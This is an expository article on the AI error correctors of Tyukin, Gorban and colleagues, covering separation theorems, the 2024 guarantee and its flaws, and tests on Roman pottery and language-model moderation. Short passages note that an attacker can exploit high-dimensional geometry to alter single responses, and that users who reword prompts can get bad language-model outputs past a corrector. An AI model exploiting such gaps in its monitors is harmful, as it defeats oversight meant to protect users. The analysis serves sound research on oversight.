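# "Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees": the error correctors of Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues

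## Earlier error correctors and their reliance on high-dimensional data

An AI error corrector is a small device added to a trained AI system. It checks the system's decisions and blocks those that look wrong, without changing the system itself. In *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) showed how to build one for a classifier, a system that gives each input one label from a finite list. Their corrector accepts or rejects each label. It comes with lower bounds on the probability that it rejects a label given that the label is wrong, and on the probability that it accepts a label given that the label is right. When it rejects a label, an operator can give no answer or hand the case to a person.

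The work has nine authors, among them the mathematicians Ivan Tyukin of King's College London and Alexander Gorban of the University of Leicester, and two archaeologists, because one of the tests sorts pieces of Roman pottery. The shorter of its two versions is a conference paper (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024). *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* proves the central theorem and reports the pottery test. "Weakly supervised" means that the corrector needs only a modest number of labelled examples. The longer version, in the journal *Information Sciences*, adds a test on large language models and covers settings where some classes become more or less common over time.

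Gorban had worked on correctors with Tyukin since 2016, and much of the mathematics below is theirs. He died on 21 September 2025, according to the DAMDID conference's memorial page, *Alexander N. Gorban*.

### Why correct from outside

This line of work starts from the view that AI systems will continue to make errors. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning*, attribute these errors mainly to uncertainty, because training data never cover everything the world can produce and a deployed system seldom meets data from the distribution it learned from. They give several reasons why retraining the system after every error is rarely practical. Preserving the old skills requires the full original training set, which the operator may not have, and each round takes a lot of computing. Retraining can also introduce new errors, and nobody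 can guarantee that the old skills will survive or know in advance how likely the damage is. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples requires fewer resources but raises the same concern about damage.

A device added from outside avoids most of this. The original system remains intact inside the combined one, so an operator who dislikes the correction can remove it. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) set four requirements for an ideal corrector. It should be simple, leave the system's skills alone wherever the system already works, have fast and non-iterative training, and not undo earlier fixes. Non-iterative training means that the builder computes the corrector from a formula in one step instead of making thousands of small adjustments. Gorban and colleagues meet the last requirement by treating the system and its first corrector as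 a new system, to which they attach the next corrector. Leaving existing skills alone is the hard requirement, since a rule that catches an error may also catch correct decisions that resemble it.

### How the earlier corrector works

The corrector represents each decision by a list of n numbers, called features, which a feature map computes from the input. For a neural network, these are often the activations of an inner layer. Each decision is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the builder collects two groups of points, one from known errors and one from correct decisions. Human inspectors or another AI system must first find and label the errors.

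Next the builder computes a Fisher linear discriminant, a classical formula for a weighted sum of features that pulls two groups apart. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, where "legacy" just means already built, take the weights to be

w = (C_err + C_ok)⁻¹ (m_err − m_ok).

Here m_err and m_ok are the average points of the errors and of the correct decisions, and C_err and C_ok are the covariance matrices, which record how much the features vary and how far they vary together. Without the inverse matrix, the weights would simply point from the average correct decision towards the average error. The matrix discounts directions in which the points scatter widely anyway. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives one number per decision, the score. In this older work a high score suggests an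 error. (The 2024 paper turns the sign round, so that low scores do.)

The 2016 paper then sets a threshold at the lowest score among the known errors, so the corrector catches all of them, along with any correct decision that scores at least as high. The corrector computes the score of every new decision and leaves those below the threshold alone. For the rest, it can send a warning, substitute another answer or delete the answer. The whole procedure takes little computation. According to the 2018 paper, it requires work proportional to the number of examples M, plus the inversion of one n-by-n matrix, whereas a support vector machine, a common iterative method for finding a separating plane, typically takes between M² and M³ steps.

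Gorban and colleagues tested the method in 2016 on a pedestrian detector. They trained VGG-11, a neural network for images, on 114,000 pictures with pedestrians and 375,000 without, and then looked for false positives, patches where the network detected a pedestrian but there was none. They used the 4,096 activations of the second-to-last fully connected layer as features. Many of these activations are correlated, which left the covariance matrix too close to singular to invert, so the team first projected the points onto their principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

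With 50 components, a discriminant built for one false positive separated it from all 114,000 true positives, and this held for each of 25 randomly chosen errors. A cruder rule that ignored the covariance had lost about 2% of the true positives on average. Removing 25 errors with a single discriminant took more components. The errors and true positives still overlapped at 50 components, but above 87 they separated perfectly every time.

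That impressive figure covers only the examples from which the authors built the rule. Results were more mixed on a fresh video from the streets of Nottingham, with 2,896 true and 189 false detections. A corrector built on one false positive from the video removed no true detections, but as the authors built it on more of them, it removed more and more true detections. It also removed considerably more false positives than they had built it on. This is perhaps the most useful finding, since a corrector that only recognises old errors is of little value. Still, these errors came from the same video, where neighbouring frames look alike.

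### Why many dimensions help

Such a crude rule can pick one point out of a hundred thousand because the data are high-dimensional. On a flat sheet it usually fails, since a point in the middle of a cloud has neighbours on every side and no straight line can cut it off alone. In high dimensions, nearly every point of a random cloud lies at its edge. The 2016 paper reports a simulation with 10,000 random points drawn from a cube. The share of points that a simple linear rule could cut off from all the others was about 4 in 10,000 in two dimensions, 27% in ten dimensions and 99.9% in thirty.

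Results that turn this observation into mathematics go by the name of stochastic separation theorems. They state that a simple linear rule can, with high probability, separate a random point in high dimension from a very large set of others. The basic one is short enough to derive here. First move the data so that their average sits at the origin, and rescale them so that the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. The covariance matrix then drops out of the formula. Let x be the point of an error and y the point of a correct decision, and write (x,y) for their inner product, the sum of the products of their coordinates. For a number α between 0 and 1, x is Fisher separable from y with threshold α if

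(x,y) ≤ α(x,x).

The weights are now the coordinates of x. The error's score is (x,x), and the condition is that the correct decision's score is at most α(x,x).

Now suppose that all the points lie in the unit ball, the set of points at distance at most 1 from the origin, and that x falls in it uniformly at random. Separation from a given y fails when (x,y) > α(x,x). Dividing by α and completing the square turns the failure condition into

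‖x − y/(2α)‖ < ‖y‖/(2α).

So the bad positions for x form a ball around the point y/(2α). Its radius is at most 1/(2α), because y has length at most 1. Volume in n dimensions grows with the nth power of the radius, and the bad ball therefore takes up at most a fraction (1/(2α))ⁿ of the unit ball. With N correct decisions there are N bad balls, and the probability that x lands in at least one of them is at most

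N(1/(2α))ⁿ.

For α above 1/2, the number in brackets is below 1, so its powers shrink quickly. The argument holds wherever the correct decisions lie, even if they are tightly clustered, as long as the error is random.

With α = 0.8 and a million correct decisions, the probability of failure in 100 dimensions is at most about 4×10⁻¹⁵, because 0.625¹⁰⁰ is about 4×10⁻²¹. In 10 dimensions, 0.625¹⁰ is about 0.009, so the bound is about 9,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound first drops below 1 at 30 dimensions, and at 50 it is about 6 in 100,000.

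An attacker can exploit the same geometry by using a simple rule to single out one input and change the response to that input alone. DAMDID lists this link between ease of repair and vulnerability among the results of Gorban's research.

### What the theorems assume

Real features do not fill a ball uniformly, and much of the work from 2018 to 2021 went into weakening that assumption. Most of the theorems still require that the distribution has no heavy tails, so that points very far from the centre are very rare, and that no region of small volume has a large probability. In the basic theorem of Gorban and colleagues from 2018, all points lie in the unit ball, which rules out heavy tails, and the probability density of x nowhere exceeds C/rⁿ times the uniform density, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The bound on the probability of failure becomes NC(1/(2rα))ⁿ.

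The 2021 paper gives an example with α = 0.8, r = 0.9 and C = 1. In 100 dimensions, the density can be up to 37,600 times the uniform density, and x is still separable from almost 7×10¹³ points with 99% probability. In 10 dimensions, the same formula does not guarantee this for even one point. Other theorems apply to wider families, such as the log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve and other densities with a single hump. But some of these theorems only establish that certain constants exist, without giving their values, so an operator cannot use them to calculate a number.

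These conditions are hard to check. A limit on the density has to hold everywhere in a space of dozens or hundreds of dimensions, and the number of small regions to inspect grows exponentially with n. An operator with a few thousand examples cannot rule out that the density exceeds the limit in some small region. The condition also applies to x, the error, and errors are usually the group with the fewest examples.

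Researchers who have looked for such clusters in real data have often found them. In 2018 Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues tested 13,233 photographs of famous people, using 128 features from FaceNet, a network that places pictures of the same person close together. They reduced these features to 57 principal components. At α = 0.8, 31% of the photographs could not be separated from at least one other. Nearly all of these failures came from other pictures of the same person. When they compared each photograph only with pictures of different people, 55 failed. They also scaled every point to unit length and compared the data with points spread evenly over a sphere. The photographs behaved as if they had between 14 and 27 dimensions, depending on α and on which pairs were counted. As a rough guide, with α = 0.8 and N = 13,233, the simple bound above gives a failure probability of at most 3×10⁻⁸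 for 57 dimensions. For 16 dimensions, the value they found at α = 0.8 when they counted all pairs, the bound is about 7, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

In 2021, Gorban and colleagues allowed for dense lumps in the data by modelling it as many small clusters. They proved theorems about separating these clusters and proposed giving each cluster of errors its own corrector, with a dispatcher to route each case. The design is sensible, and the model is probably closer to real data. But the cluster centres must themselves be free of dense lumps, and the dimension must still be high. For clusters of radius 0.1, with α = r = 0.9 and C = 1, the theorem separates a random cluster from about 93,000 others with 99% probability in 100 dimensions, but in 25 dimensions it does not guarantee separation from even one.

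In 2024, Tyukin and colleagues tried to avoid both assumptions. They wanted guarantees that hold for features of any dimension and data from any distribution, and that an operator can calculate from the examples used to build the corrector. They still assumed that these examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future cases. The 2018 paper had tried to relax this assumption, on the ground that data in real operation practically never satisfy it.

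## How the 2024 corrector works and what its theorem guarantees

Unlike the earlier theorems, the 2024 theorem of Tyukin and colleagues does not establish that a simple rule will probably separate errors from correct decisions. Their corrector may separate them well or badly, and the operator finds out which by counting labelled examples. Because the corrector reduces each decision to a single number before the counting starts, the guarantee does not depend on the number of features.

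### Building the corrector

The builder starts with a trained classifier, a feature map and a fresh set of labelled examples, meaning examples that nobody used to train the classifier or choose the features. The builder also needs a score for each label. This score can now follow any rule, linear or not, as long as low scores suggest an error.

To set the threshold for a label such as "cat", the builder runs the classifier on the fresh examples, collects those that it labels "cat", and uses the true labels to separate the right decisions from the wrong ones. The builder then picks a number Δ between 0 and 1. If there are M wrong decisions, the threshold is the kth smallest of their scores, where k is ΔM rounded up, so at least a fraction Δ of the known errors score at or below it. The corrector rejects every "cat" decision that scores at or below the threshold and accepts the rest. Every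 other label gets its own threshold in the same way.

For one class of pottery, Tyukin and colleagues had 288 known errors and set Δ to 0.9167, which puts the threshold at the 264th smallest error score. For another class, they had 45 known errors and set Δ to 0.7778, which puts the threshold at the 35th smallest.

The corrector only detects errors. The correctors that Gorban and colleagues described in 2021 also have a second part, which makes a new decision. Without that part, a rejection doesn't identify the right label when there are more than two.

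### The two guarantees

Theorem 1 of the conference paper gives two lower bounds for each label. Let M be the number of known errors with that label, N the number of known correct decisions, and a the share of those N correct decisions that score at or below the threshold. Then

P(reject, given that the label is wrong) ≥ ρ(Δ, M),

P(accept, given that the label is right) ≥ 1 − ψ(a, N).

The two functions are

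ρ(Δ, M) = sup max(Δ − ε, 0) · (1 − 2exp(−2Mε²)),

ψ(a, N) = inf [2exp(−2Nε²) + min(1, a + ε)].

Here "sup" and "inf" mean the largest and smallest values that the expression reaches or approaches as ε varies over the numbers above 0 and up to 1.

The rejection guarantee depends only on Δ and M, so an operator can compute it before scoring any examples. For Δ = 0.9167 and 288 errors, the best ε is about 0.095 and ρ is about 0.81. For Δ = 0.7778 and 45 errors, ρ is only about 0.55. The acceptance guarantee requires scoring known correct decisions. If 40 out of 400 score at or below the threshold, a is 0.1 and ψ is about 0.19. The corrector then accepts 90% of the correct decisions in the sample, and the theorem guarantees about 81% for new ones.

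The rejection guarantee holds for any score. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the input. With Δ = 0.9, the corrector will still reject about 90% of the wrong decisions, but it will also reject about 90% of the right ones. A high rejection guarantee is therefore no evidence that the corrector can distinguish errors from correct decisions. To judge that, an operator also needs the acceptance guarantee.

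The theorem requires the examples to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It also requires that the builder chose the classifier, the feature map and the scores without using these examples, and that the examples include at least one right and one wrong decision for every label.

The condition on the scores is the easiest to break. If the builder computes a Fisher discriminant from the same errors that later set the threshold, the discriminant tends to give those errors lower scores than it gives new ones. The threshold is then too low, and the corrector misses more errors than the theorem allows. To avoid this, a builder needs separate sets of examples for the score and the threshold. This is difficult when errors are scarce, and in the pottery test the authors used a single set for both.

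### Why the theorem holds

The proof relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result about how well a sample represents the distribution behind it. Take the M error scores and plot, for every number s, the share of them at or below s. The plot is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1. The true distribution has a curve of its own, which gives the probability that a new error scores at or below s. The inequality limits the largest vertical gap between the staircase and the curve:

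P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2Mε²).

It holds for every distribution.

Now fix ε and call a sample good if its largest gap is at most ε. The builder chose the threshold so that the staircase has a height of at least Δ there. In a good sample, the true curve is at most ε lower at that point, so a new error scores at or below the threshold, and the corrector rejects it, with probability at least Δ − ε. A sample is good with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Mε²). The proof assumes the worst case for bad samples, that their correctors reject no errors. Multiplying the two probability bounds gives the expression inside ρ. The argument works for every ε, so the operator may use whichever gives the highest bound.

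With 288 errors and ε = 0.095, for example, at most 1.1% of samples are bad. For good samples, the guarantee is 0.9167 − 0.095, or about 0.82. Multiplying this by 0.989, the minimum share of good samples, gives 0.81.

The acceptance bound comes from the same argument, applied to the scores of the correct decisions. In the worst case, the corrector rejects every correct decision when the sample is bad, so the probability of a wrongful rejection is at most the expression inside ψ, which is a + ε plus the probability of a bad sample.

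### A better bound from the same assumptions

Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds approach their limits slowly as the number of examples grows. They attribute this to the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which they say is tight and could be improved only with extra information about the distribution. They are right about the inequality, since no constant smaller than 2 would work for all distributions and all ε. But the rejection guarantee may not be the best possible, because the inequality bounds the gap at every possible threshold at once and the corrector uses only one threshold.

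A much simpler argument works for that one threshold. The M known error scores and the score of a new error are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1. It is at or below the kth smallest of the known scores exactly when it is among the k smallest of all M + 1, which has probability k/(M + 1). Ties can only raise this probability.

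This is a standard result in conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees of this kind to predictions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) calls it the quantile lemma and proves it in a few lines. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) derives it from exchangeability, the condition that the values are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy this condition, so the argument needs no assumptions beyond those of Theorem 1.

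The guarantee k/(M + 1) is much stronger than ρ. For 288 errors it is 264/289, or 0.91, compared with 0.81 for ρ. For 45 errors it is 35/46, or 0.76, compared with 0.55. In the second case, the operator can promise that the corrector will miss at most 24% of errors on average, while Theorem 1 allows for 45%. When ties are impossible, k/(M + 1) is the exact probability of catching an error, so it cannot be improved without knowing more about the distribution.

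The difference also affects how many errors an operator has to find and label. For a rejection guarantee of 0.9 with Δ fixed at 0.95, Theorem 1 requires about 1,450 known errors, while the ranking argument requires nine.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all thresholds at once, so it still holds if the builder chooses a threshold after looking at the scores. The ranking argument requires the builder to fix k beforehand. The difference matters because Tyukin and colleagues suggest that an operator could choose Δ by deciding how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, which means trying several thresholds on the data and keeping the best. It doesn't help a builder who fixes Δ in advance, as Theorem 1 requires.

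### One corrector and the average over many

Both ρ and k/(M + 1) are averages over the samples a builder might have collected. If many builders each drew their own 288 errors and set Δ to 0.9167, their correctors would reject at least 91% of new errors on average. Some would reject more and some less, because a builder who happens to draw errors with unusually low scores will set the threshold too low.

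A test by Tibshirani and colleagues illustrates the averaging. They took 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and split them at random 5,000 times. Each time, they used a quarter of the data to set a threshold that should cover 90% of new cases. Coverage averaged 90.2% over all the splits but varied from split to split.

An operator runs one corrector, so a statement about that corrector is more useful, and the proof above contains one. With confidence 1 − δ, the sample is good for ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2M)), and the corrector then rejects new errors with probability at least Δ − ε. For 288 errors and 95% confidence, ε is 0.080 and the bound is 0.84. This is higher than ρ because the calculation of ρ includes the bad samples and treats their correctors as rejecting nothing.

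If the threshold is fixed in advance, the operator can get a better lower bound on the true rejection probability here too. If that probability were p, the binomial distribution would give the chance of rejecting at least k of the M known errors. The p at which this chance is 5% is the lower bound, with 95% confidence. It is about 0.88 for 288 errors and 0.65 for 45.

| Lower bound on the probability of rejecting an error | 288 errors, Δ = 0.9167 | 45 errors, Δ = 0.7778 |
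|---|---|---|
| Average over samples, Theorem 1 (ρ) | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Average over samples, ranking argument | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| One corrector, 95% confidence, all thresholds at once | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| One corrector, 95% confidence, one fixed threshold | 0.88 | 0.65 |

For the operator with nine known errors, the average guarantee is 0.9, but the bound for the one corrector in use is lower, about 0.72 at 95% confidence.

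### A gap in the acceptance guarantee

The acceptance bound has a different problem and is not quite true as stated. It contains a, a frequency that the builder observes in the sample, and the theorem doesn't allow for the chance that an unlucky sample makes this frequency far too low. The rejection bound doesn't have this problem because it contains only Δ and M, which are fixed once the builder knows how many errors there are.

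The proof mistakenly treats the observed frequency as a fixed number, so the theorem's guarantee can fail. Suppose the corrector would reject half of all correct decisions, and the builder has only ten correct decisions to check it on. With probability 1 in 1,024, all ten scores are above the threshold. Then a is 0 and ψ(0, 10) is about 0.48, so the theorem implies that the corrector accepts at least 52% of correct decisions, when it actually accepts 50%.

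With ten correct decisions, the probability of drawing a sample that breaks the bound is at most about 1%, and it shrinks as N grows. The bound also holds on average, because a is correct on average and ψ is never smaller than a. But an operator who wants a reliable claim should state it with a confidence level, as for rejection. In the example where 40 of the 400 correct decisions scored at or below the threshold, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the corrector accepts at least 83% of correct decisions.

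### From single labels to the whole system

Both guarantees apply to one label at a time, but an operator may prefer a single figure for the whole system. The conference paper has formulas for combining the labels, but their weights are wrong. For rejection, Tyukin and colleagues weight each label's guarantee by the probability that the true label is a different one. With five labels these weights add up to 4, so if every label had a guarantee of 0.5, the combined probability would have to be at least 2. The correct weight for rejection is the share of all errors that carry that label. For acceptance, the correct weight is the label's share of all correct decisions, but the paper uses the share of all inputs that truly have that label. The operator can estimate both correct weights from the corrector's own examples.

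Even with the right weights, neither guarantee gives the probability that an accepted decision is wrong, which is usually what a user wants to know. That probability also depends on how often the underlying classifier errs. Suppose the corrector rejects exactly 81% of wrong "cat" labels and accepts exactly 81% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 such labels are wrong, it accepts 19 wrong and 729 right ones, so 2.5% of the accepted labels are wrong. If 800 are wrong, it accepts 152 wrong and 162 right ones, so 48% of the accepted labels are wrong.

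In the journal version, Tyukin and colleagues address this side of the problem with upper and lower bounds on the probability of errors in the corrected system. These bounds also hold for any distribution and any sample size, and an operator can compute them from the corrector's training data alone. For a single label, the two guarantees of Theorem 1 already lead to a simple upper bound. If a fraction e of the classifier's "cat" labels are wrong, and the corrector rejects at least a fraction r of the wrong ones and accepts at least a fraction s of the right ones, then the share of accepted "cat" labels that are wrong is at most

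e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s).

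## Tests on Roman pottery and on language models

Tyukin and colleagues first tested their corrector on a classifier that identifies the form of a vessel from a photograph of a sherd, a piece of the broken pot. The classifier was wrong on more than half of new photographs. The conference paper reports the results mostly as counts, from which several of the most important figures can be calculated.

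### The sherds and the classifier

The sherds are terra sigillata, a high-quality tableware that potters made on the wheel across the Roman Empire. Archaeologists use it to study how people ate and drank. It comes in a limited number of standard forms, many of which have numbers from the German archaeologist Hans Dragendorff's classification. The test used the cups Dr27, Dr33 and Dr35 and the bowls Dr37 and Dr38.

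Deep networks need far more examples than archaeology usually has. Núñez Jareño, van Helden and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Scarce Information*, add that pots break in so many ways that a classifier for sherds needs even more pictures than one for whole vessels. The forms are also unevenly represented, because some were more popular in Roman times, some are sturdier, and excavators and museums have been selective about what they keep. The 2024 training set had 13,994 photographs of the form Dr37 and only 639 of Dr35.

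The photographs come from Arch-I-Scan, a project that Penelope Allison and Tyukin set up to identify Roman tableware automatically. The project's archive holds 197,260 photographs of 28,158 sherds from four British collections (Allison and van Helden, *The Arch-I-Scan Project, 2019-2023*, 2026).

Tyukin and colleagues built the classifier from InceptionV3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They gave it new final layers for the five forms. When they trained it on real sherds alone, it overfitted, meaning it memorised its training pictures and did badly on others. They therefore trained it first on 80,640 simulated pictures of each form and then on 35,255 photographs of real sherds. Núñez Jareño and colleagues had developed this approach on near-complete vessels from the Museum of London, using simulated pots based on the profile drawings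 in a standard handbook. On those vessels, it raised accuracy by up to 20% over networks trained only on ImageNet before the real photographs.

The network did much worse on sherds. Even on the photographs it had trained on, it was right only 56% of the time, and it labelled 78% of them Dr37. It recognised 98% of the Dr37 sherds but only 13% of the Dr33 sherds, and it mislabelled 8,116 of the 10,022 Dr33 photographs as Dr37. A shortage of training examples can't be the whole reason, because Dr33 was the second most common form in the training set.

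### Building the corrector

The team used another 3,540 photographs to build the corrector. They took the 512 outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features and reduced them to 14 principal components, which kept 99.87% of the variance among the correct decisions. They then gave each label its own Fisher score and threshold, with Δ ranging from 0.7778 for Dr38 to 0.9622 for Dr37.

Fourteen dimensions are far too few for the earlier theory to give a useful guarantee. The classifier was right on 1,528 of the 3,540 photographs. For that many correct decisions, the simple separation bound with α = 0.8 gives a failure probability of at most 2.1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The dimension doesn't appear in the new theorem, so the team could compress the features this far and still calculate a guarantee.

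### What the corrector gained and what it cost

The following counts are for the photographs from which the team built the corrector.

| Label | Times given | Right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr27 | 709 | 421 | 145 | 28 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Dr33 | 160 | 107 | 78 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Dr35 | 98 | 34 | 26 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
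| Dr37 | 2,432 | 870 | 182 | 61 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Dr38 | 141 | 96 | 75 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Precision is the share of the answers naming a form that are right. Tyukin and colleagues call the figures in the last column "conditional recall" and compare them with the classifier's recall, the share of a form's true members that it labels correctly. This comparison is a mistake because they group their counts by the classifier's label, not by the true form. The Dr37 counts total 2,432, although only 900 of the photographs show Dr37.

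The mistake makes the corrector look better in some places and worse in others. The score for Dr27 appears to rise from 0.44 to 0.84, when precision actually rose from 0.59. The score for Dr37 appears to fall from 0.98 to 0.75. The team tells readers not to worry about this fall, since a classifier that always gives the same label has perfect recall for that label, but precision for Dr37 actually more than doubled.

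Recall fell for every form. The corrector rejected 93% of the wrong labels but also 67% of the right ones. It kept only 145 of the 421 correct Dr27 labels and 182 of the 870 correct Dr37 labels, so the share of Dr37 sherds that the system identified correctly fell from 97% to 20%. The corrected system labelled 18% of the photographs and was right on 77% of those, whereas the uncorrected system was right on 43% of all photographs.

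The team then ran the corrected system on 887 photographs, the same number as in the classifier's own test set. The classifier's recall on that set, combined with the new counts, implies that it was right on about 372 of them, or 42%. After correction the system answered on 157, again 18%, and was right on 108 of those, or 69%. Precision rose for all five labels:

- Dr27 from about 0.63 to 0.81
- Dr33 from 0.48 to 0.69
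- Dr35 from 0.57 to 0.65
- Dr37 from 0.30 to 0.47
- Dr38 from 0.71 to 0.74

The gain for Dr38 is small because the corrector hardly distinguished correct labels from wrong ones there. It accepted 31 of the 37 correct labels (84%) and 11 of the 15 wrong ones (73%).

Most of the classifier's errors were false Dr37 labels, so an operator could instead reject every Dr37 label and accept all others. This rule would accept the labels on 36% of the test photographs, and about 63% of those would be right. The corrector is more accurate, at 69%, but it gives 108 right answers, compared with about 199 for the rule. The rule never identifies a Dr37 bowl, but the corrector identified only 15 out of 182. A cut-off on the network's own confidence in its label would be a more serious alternative, and it takes no work to build. Tyukin and colleagues do not report a comparison with one.

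The corrected system would have left 730 of the 887 photographs to a specialist, and 49 of the 157 answers it did give would have been wrong. That is an improvement on a classifier whose answers are mostly wrong, but an archaeologist would still find it hard to catalogue a collection with it.

### Errors that got past the corrector

For each label, Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the probability that the corrector accepts a wrong decision. To check this guarantee, the next table compares the bound with the errors the corrector accepted in the test.

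| Label | Known errors | Most that the algorithm should accept | Accepted | Share accepted | Bound | Share accepted on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr27 | 288 | 24 | 28 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Dr33 | 53 | 11 | 19 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Dr35 | 64 | 12 | 21 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Dr37 | 1,562 | 59 | 61 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Dr38 | 45 | 10 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

On the test photographs, the corrector accepted 7 of the 12 wrong Dr35 labels and 11 of the 15 wrong Dr38 labels. Both shares are well above the bound, which Tyukin and colleagues attribute to the small number of wrong labels in the test set.

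The results on the photographs used to build the corrector contain an odder discrepancy, which the team does not discuss. The threshold for Dr38 is defined as the 35th smallest of the 45 error scores, so the corrector can accept at most 10 of these errors. It accepted 18. It also accepted too many errors for every other label, though only two too many for Dr37. Chance can't explain this, because the algorithm fixes the number in advance on these same examples. The thresholds used must have been lower than the published values of Δ imply. The team writes that it "generally followed" the algorithm, but does not say how it departed from it here. Each Δ also equals a whole number of errors divided by the total (0.7925 is 42/53, for example), which suggests that the team set the thresholds first and calculated Δ from them, perhaps using an earlier version of the scores.

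This affects how plausible the small-sample explanation is. Suppose the team had built the scores from separate data. If the thresholds were where the published Δ puts them, then by the ranking argument the corrector would accept 11 or more of 15 new Dr38 errors about once in 1,700 tests, and 7 or more of 12 new Dr35 errors about once in 130, so bad luck would be a poor explanation. If the thresholds were instead where the counts imply, letting through 18 of the 45 known Dr38 errors and 21 of the 64 known Dr35 errors, the chances would rise to about 1 in 40 and 1 in 11. Bad luck would then be possible, though still unlikely for Dr38.

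The other likely cause, which the team admits, is that they had too few labelled photographs and so used the same examples to fit the scores and set the thresholds. This tends to put the thresholds too low. They also used these examples to choose the 14 principal components. The team argues that Fisher discriminants are stable enough to keep the effect small if the covariance matrices are well conditioned, meaning that inverting them does not magnify small inaccuracies.

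That argument is reasonable for Dr37, where the team fitted 14 weights to 2,432 examples. It is much weaker for Dr35, with 98 examples, and Dr38, with 141. The results fit this pattern fairly well, since the share of accepted errors hardly changed between the two sets of photographs for Dr37 and Dr27 but rose sharply for Dr35 and Dr38. Dr33 is an exception, because its share fell even though it had only 160 examples. The test set contained only 16 wrong Dr33 labels, though, so that fall may not mean much.

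### Photographs of the same sherd

The photographs may also violate the theorem's main assumption, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Allison and van Helden report that the project aimed to take six photographs of each sherd, plus a magnified one of the clay. If the network misclassifies one photograph of a sherd, it will probably misclassify some of the others. Fifteen wrong labels could then come from as few as three sherds, and a sample of three is far more likely to be unrepresentative than a sample of fifteen. This would make the small-sample explanation more plausible, but it would also weaken the guarantee, because the 45 known errors would provide much less information than 45 independent ones.

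The conference paper does not specify how the team divided the photographs between the corrector's examples and the test set. If both sets included views of the same sherd, the test results are probably too good.

The two sets also differ in their mix of forms. Dr35 made up 9% of the photographs used to build the corrector and 16% of the test photographs. This changes which sherds are wrongly labelled Dr38, for instance, and so can change how often the corrector catches these errors. The rejection guarantee assumes that the mix stays the same.

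The corrector also accepted fewer correct labels than Theorem 1 guarantees. The paper prints no bounds for acceptance, but applying the theorem to the counts for Dr37 gives a minimum of 14.5% of correct labels. In the test, the corrector accepted 15 of about 173, or 9%. Sample size and overfitting probably don't explain the shortfall, since the samples are fairly large and 14 weights fitted to 2,432 examples should not overfit much. The changed mix of forms can't explain it either, because all of these are Dr37 sherds that the classifier labelled correctly. The remaining explanations are repeated views of the same sherds or some other difference between the two sets of photographs, such as the collection they came from.

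Researchers can now repeat the experiment to try to settle these questions, because the archive that Allison and van Helden describe stores the photographs of each sherd in a separate folder. They could put all the views of a sherd on the same side of the split and use one group of sherds for the scores and another for the thresholds. Repeating the split many times would also help. Núñez Jareño and colleagues used 20 different divisions of their vessels to reduce the influence of a small sample, whereas the 2024 conference paper reports only one.

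### Moderating language models

In the journal version, Tyukin and colleagues add a second task, moderating the responses of large language models without retraining or fine-tuning them. Theorem 1 covers only systems that choose from a finite list of labels, whereas a language model can write free text. Multiple-choice questions fit the theorem directly, with the letters of the options as labels. For free text, an operator can give every response the single label "fit to send" and ask people to mark a sample of responses as right or wrong. The theorem then applies, and its two guarantees concern the share of bad responses that the corrector blocks and the share of good ones that it lets through.

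With language models, the difficulty moves to marking which responses are errors. Specialists sometimes disagree about whether a sherd comes from a Dr27 cup, but the question has one answer. Whether a response is wrong depends on what the operator counts as an error, such as a false statement, a missing caveat or harmful advice. The guarantee covers only the kind of error the markers had in mind, and their mistakes carry over into it.

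The sample also has to resemble future use. Tyukin and colleagues describe their target as "random AI errors", which for a language model excludes the many errors that people provoke deliberately. Those people may keep rewording their questions until one gets past the corrector. Their questions are not independent draws from the distribution that supplied the examples, so a corrector with a rejection guarantee of 0.9 could block far fewer than 90% of the bad responses they obtain.

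## What the guarantee is worth in deployment

### The cost of finding errors

A corrector takes very little computation to build or run. Tyukin and colleagues also expect it to need little labelling, because their bounds become useful with "mere dozens or hundreds of labeled errors".

The more accurate the classifier, the more of its decisions a person has to check to find enough errors to build a corrector. The pottery network made 2,012 errors on 3,540 labelled photographs. A network that is wrong 1% of the time would make about 35 errors on the same photographs, or seven for each of the five labels. To find 50 errors per label, a person would have to check about 5,000 decisions per label, or five million for a classifier with 1,000 labels.

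Checking only the decisions that look suspicious would find errors faster, but it would break the guarantee. Errors that look suspicious tend to have low scores, so a threshold set on them would be too low for ordinary errors, and the corrector would miss more errors than the theorem allows.

### When to refer a case to a person

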